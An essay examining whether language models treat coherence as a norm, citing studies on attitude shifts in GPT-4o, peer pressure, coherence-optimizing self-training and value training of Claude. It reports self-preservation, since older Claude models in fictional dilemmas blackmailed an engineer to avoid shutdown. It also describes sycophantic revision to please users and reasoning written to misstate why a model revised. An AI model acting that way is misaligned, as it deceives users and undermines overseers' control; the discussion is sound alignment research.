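Suppose a model puts the chance that Bertrand Russell was left-handed at 60% and, half an hour later in the same chat, puts the chance that he wasn't at 50%. Nobody will use either figure. If the model accepts coherence as a norm, it should correct one of them when it notices the conflict, even if the user hasn't noticed. If it imitates people, its behaviour depends on the sort of person the conversation suggests. It might correct itself in a chat that reads like a statistics seminar but ignore the conflict in one that reads like small talk. If developers rewarded consistent probabilities, the model probably wouldn't have given conflicting figures, provided the question resembles those used in training.

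| | Accepts the norm | Imitates people who accept it | Learned from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inconsistency costs nothing | Corrects it if that is easy | Corrects it where a person in that conversation would | Avoids it on questions like those in training |
| Nobody has pointed it out | Corrects it after noticing it | Often leaves it alone | Avoids it on questions like those in training |
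| Someone else is inconsistent | Regards it as a mistake, though it may be too polite to mention it | Criticizes it, perhaps more readily than its own | No prediction, unless training also rewarded criticism |

A model's criticism of other people's incoherence is weak evidence on its own that the model has learned coherence as a norm, because developers train models to find errors in users' work. The evidence would be stronger if the model applied the same standard to its own work.

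Rewards can also teach a model to please people. If users give higher ratings to a model that backs down, it may learn to revise an answer whenever someone objects. It will then seem to care about consistency when a user accuses it of contradicting itself, but it will revise just as readily when the accusation is false.

The line between accepting a norm and imitating people who accept it isn't sharp. If accepting a norm means complying with it and treating one's own lapses as mistakes, then a model that imitated a consistent person in every conversation, and in every change it made to its own code, would count as accepting the norm. Someone forecasting its behaviour would not need to know whether it was imitating. The distinction matters when the model imitates different people in different contexts.

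### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that this discomfort motivates people to restore consistency. They don't always do so sensibly. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn that their habit is dangerous. A rational agent would stop, but a smoker is more likely to find fault with the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

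Banaji, with Lehr, Saichandran and other colleagues (2025), looked for something similar in GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. *Kernels of Selfhood* used a standard procedure in which experimenters get someone to argue for a position they don't hold. People often move towards the position afterwards, but mainly if they think they chose to argue for it. Someone whose employer told them to argue for it can explain their behaviour by the employer's demand.

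In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to rely on what it had just written, and asked it four questions about Putin's leadership. After the essays about Putin, its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had argued.

The second study used 900 essays, with 150 in each of six groups. The researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay in some groups. In others they said it could choose freely, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The average ratings, in standard deviations above or below the overall mean, were:

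| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Lehr and colleagues considered whether the shift occurs simply because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a text that begins by praising Putin is likely to go on praising him. This probably explains part of the result, since GPT-4o's ratings also moved when it had no choice, which is unusual in people. But it doesn't explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o was offered a choice. The researchers also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin, and found that differences in quality didn't account for the effect either. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something analogous to the human drive for consistency and the sense of self behind it, but they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles ours.

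I think imitation explains the result at least as well. Someone reading a transcript in which a person voluntarily writes in praise of Putin would guess that this person likes him more than someone whose boss demanded the essay does. A model that predicts what the writer would say next should likewise predict more favorable views from the volunteer. The psychologist Daryl Bem explained the human results similarly, proposing that people infer their own attitudes from observing their own behavior. Neither explanation requires discomfort or a rule against inconsistency.

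The study gives little support to the idea that GPT-4o accepts coherence as a norm, because the model had no inconsistency to correct. Disliking Putin is consistent with writing an essay in his favour on request. The shift in its ratings also made the model less consistent from one conversation to another. Depending on which side it had argued, its ratings of Putin differed by 1.76 standard deviations after assigned essays and by 2.32 after "freely chosen" ones.

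The size of the effects also calls for some caution. Lehr and colleagues describe them as enormous by the standards of research on people, but they measured each effect against the spread of ratings within a group, and 150 conversations with one model may well vary less than 150 people do. A smaller spread would make the same difference in ratings count as a larger effect.

Simulations suggest that not every agent built on a language model behaves this way. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) turns three theories into step-by-step decision procedures for simulated people: Festinger's, Bem's, and one based on people's wish to live up to their idea of themselves. A simpler agent, the Minimal actor, didn't change its attitudes in any condition. These simulations show that an agent can produce humanlike attitude change because its designers wrote a theory of that change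 into it. They don't repeat the Putin experiment.

### Why a model changes its answer

A model that accepts coherence as a norm should revise its answers when two of them conflict. But models also change their answers for other reasons.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice, and then gave a final answer. In one experiment, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 17.2% of the time when it could see that answer. Sticking to an earlier answer is different from having attitudes that fit together now, so this result doesn't show a commitment to consistency. If the advice was good, the model had a reason to change its mind, and seeing its first answer gave it no reason to keep that answer.

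Disagreement from peers can also be enough to change a model's opinion. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) examined this effect on topics such as green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to give in only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with it, while ChatGPT-4o-mini tended to give in at 40% to 50%. The commitments that best kept a model at "yes" differed from those that best kept it at "no". Disagreement from a majority might be some evidence that a model is wrong, but it doesn't make the model's opinions inconsistent with each other.

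Experimenters can separate the effects of good reasons and mere pressure by varying them independently. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) did this with four models, using claims that conflicted with each model's beliefs, such as that 5G radio waves cause rapid cognitive decline. It varied the authority and evidence presented with the claims. On topics that people argue about online, Llama was more easily swayed than the other models by claims framed as a challenge to the establishment. That framing would have no effect on a model that revised its beliefs only to fit the evidence.

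A similar experiment could help test whether a model accepts coherence as a norm. An experimenter could collect 100 pairs of a model's answers that conflict and 100 pairs that don't, and tell the model that every pair is inconsistent. If it revises 80 of the conflicting pairs and 70 of the others, most of its revisions are a response to the accusation. The experimenter could then show it the conflicting pairs without saying that they conflict, and label half of them as another person's. A model that accepts the norm should point out the conflicts in both halves, and should also correct its own answers without being asked.

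*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave contradictory prompts to several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and lists hedging, over-justification and sudden shifts in position as possible signs of dissonance. Only a shift in position can count as a revision, because only a shift can remove the conflict. A model that hedges may keep both answers and state them less clearly, and one that over-justifies is defending answers that still conflict.

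A model's explanation of why it revised would be useful evidence if it were reliable. But researchers may learn less from written reasoning as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could notice a conflict and resolve it without leaving a written record, or it could revise to please the user and write that it did so for consistency.

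### Training a model on its own answers

Some methods improve a model's accuracy without giving it any new correct answers to learn from. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that several of these methods work because they make a model's answers fit together better. In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and keep revising their arguments in response to each other. In bootstrapping, a model answers a series of questions with its earlier answers in view. Internal coherence maximization searches for a set of answers in which each is easy to predict from the others. The paper proves that one form of debate is an exact case of its theory and describes the other two methods as closely related.

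They measure coherence by how probable the model finds a whole set of answers:

coherence = log₂ [P(answer 1) × P(answer 2, given answer 1) × P(answer 3, given answers 1 and 2) × …]

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It gives 0.175 to each of the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mustard on burgers therefore has a total probability of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for mayonnaise, and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. A model that picks the likeliest answer to each question will pick mustard and ketchup. That combination has a probability of only 0.175, so it scores −2.51, while mayonnaise on both scores −1.74.

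Finding the best set of answers directly would take too long when there are many questions, so the procedure picks a question at random, shows the model its answers to all the others, and has it answer that question again. After many rounds, the answers tend to settle into a set to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole.

Qiu and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with sets of 100 school maths problems. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% in the best setting, averaged over 100 runs. On problems outside those sets, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. By contrast, when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to be consistent, the forecasts didn't become more accurate. Qiu and colleagues' procedure does more than make answers consistent, because each new answer also draws on what the model already knows about the subject.

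Coherence in this sense is different from having attitudes that fit together. Preferring mustard on a burger doesn't conflict with preferring ketchup on fries. And a set of answers can be easy to predict because people often make the same mistake. Suppose one question asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, and another asks whether two things can be more likely together than one of them alone. A model might assign a 50% probability to a writer answering "feminist bank teller" and "no", and 30% to "bank teller" and "no". The first pair is inconsistent, but the procedure would favour it because it scores −1 and the consistent pair scores −1.74.

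Qiu and colleagues consider a similar worry, that the procedure might settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a model's training already makes most such sets improbable, and that models which reason at length should be better at finding hidden conflicts. This reply is reasonable for the Linda case, since a model that worked through both questions would probably notice that its answers conflict. But in that case the model's reasoning would have removed the incoherence, and the objective would have helped only if the model already found conflicting answers improbable.

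An objective like this reflects a standard that the developers can choose, but it may not give the model a norm. Qiu and colleagues suggest that one could measure coherence using a model that predicts what people find easy to read, or one trained to have particular values, which would push the answers towards those qualities instead. In the maths experiment, the procedure changed only which earlier answers the model could see, not its parameters, so without those answers the model was the same as before.

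Developers could also train the model on the improved answers, and it might then keep giving coherent answers by itself. This disposition would last, like the one Arthur Samuel gave his checkers program, but it needn't include treating an incoherent answer as a mistake. Such training also complicates the test of stakes, because it raises coherence on whatever questions the developers include, however trivial. A model might have perfectly coherent credences about Russell only because he came up in training. To find out whether a model accepts the norm, an experimenter would need an incoherence that arose after training, for instance from new information in its memory, and would have to observe what the model did after detecting it.

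### Teaching values on purpose

Developers can influence whether a model picks up a norm. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The company says it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" in the document partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text the model learned from. If that is right, the model's idea of consistency will also start out as a human one.

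Anthropic also aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. Otherwise, a model could read that it should be honest and then be rewarded for flattering people. It might learn both lessons, and no amount of text about coherent values would prevent the conflict.

It is harder to establish whether a model's values hold up when it reflects on them. An online summary of a system card, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave four models the full text of the constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently endorsed the document, but only after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 12 responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4. In one response, a model wrote that the values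 "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

A model that was only imitating someone sincere might well have written the same sentence. The summary also mentions a problem of circularity. If developers train a model on a document, its approval of that document may only show that the training worked. Opus 4.6's answers are more interesting here, because noticing tensions among one's values is at least a step towards resolving them.

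Better evidence comes from what models do in situations their training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

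A later experiment used training transcripts that were much less like the test. In these, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the AI resisting temptation itself, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests. So learning to explain a standard to other people changed how the model behaved when it faced a dilemma itself.

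None of these experiments tested coherence, but a similar one could. Developers could train a model to explain to users why their conflicting credences or circular preferences need attention, then see whether it corrects its own when nothing is at stake. If it does, and a model trained only on examples of consistent answers does not, that would be good evidence that the first model had learned something more general than a way of answering.

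The developers would also have to check that the model hadn't just memorized the lesson. Kutasov and colleagues worried about this when they trained models on documents about the constitution. The models that remembered its facts best also tended to answer open-ended questions about their values better and to blackmail less often, so they had learned more than the wording. But the models answered "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think", and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. To some extent, then, the values belonged to a character that the model could play or not play, as the imitation hypothesis predicts.

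What a model learns from corrections may also depend on what it read beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the values their developers intended, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Similarly, if two models were trained on the same conversations in which an AI corrects a contradiction, one might learn that contradictions are mistakes, and the other that it should give way when a user complains.

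Lindsey is less optimistic about this kind of training in general, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov's results, in which some methods also failed to generalize. A model that corrects itself in conversation may therefore not apply the same standard when it edits its own code or memory.

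### What a learned norm would do to self-repair

A model that had learned to treat coherence as binding would repair some incoherences even when it expected no better outcome from doing so. But if it learned the norm from human text, the most it would give up just to comply (n in the earlier formula) probably varies with the kind of incoherence. People often complain about hypocrisy and plain contradiction, but rarely about credences that add up to 1.1. Suppose a model would give up 6 to remove a contradiction between two of its beliefs, but only 1 to make a pair of credences coherent. If each repair requires giving up 5 and nothing else is at stake, the model will remove the contradiction and leave the credences alone.

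Human writing also contains many defences of inconsistency, which a language model might learn too. Ralph Waldo Emerson, for example, wrote that a foolish consistency is "the hobgoblin of little minds". Some people stand by Allais's choices, and some philosophers knowingly hold all three judgements in the circle that begins with a utopia. A model that learned from them could conclude that living with such a conflict is respectable, and it might be right, given what Carlsmith says about the drawbacks of repairing one.

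A stronger norm of coherence isn't always better, because people also restore consistency the way Banaji's smoker does. A system that put agreement among its beliefs first could discard the evidence that caused the conflict, as Marta could have forgotten the notice about the bus. This would be easier for a system that can edit its memory than for a person, who has to work at forgetting an unwelcome fact and may be reminded of it. Whether a learned norm leads to good repairs therefore depends on whether the system also learned to give weight to evidence.

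Developers already use a process that resembles repair by a written standard. When Kutasov and colleagues prepared their transcripts of advice, Sonnet 4 wrote a first response, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1% after training on the rewritten advice, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Sonnet 4 improved the material that later changed a model like itself, but it did so because researchers told it to, and they chose the standard. If a future system ran this process on its own, the result would depend on which character it was playing during the rewriting and how much inconsistency that character usually tolerated.
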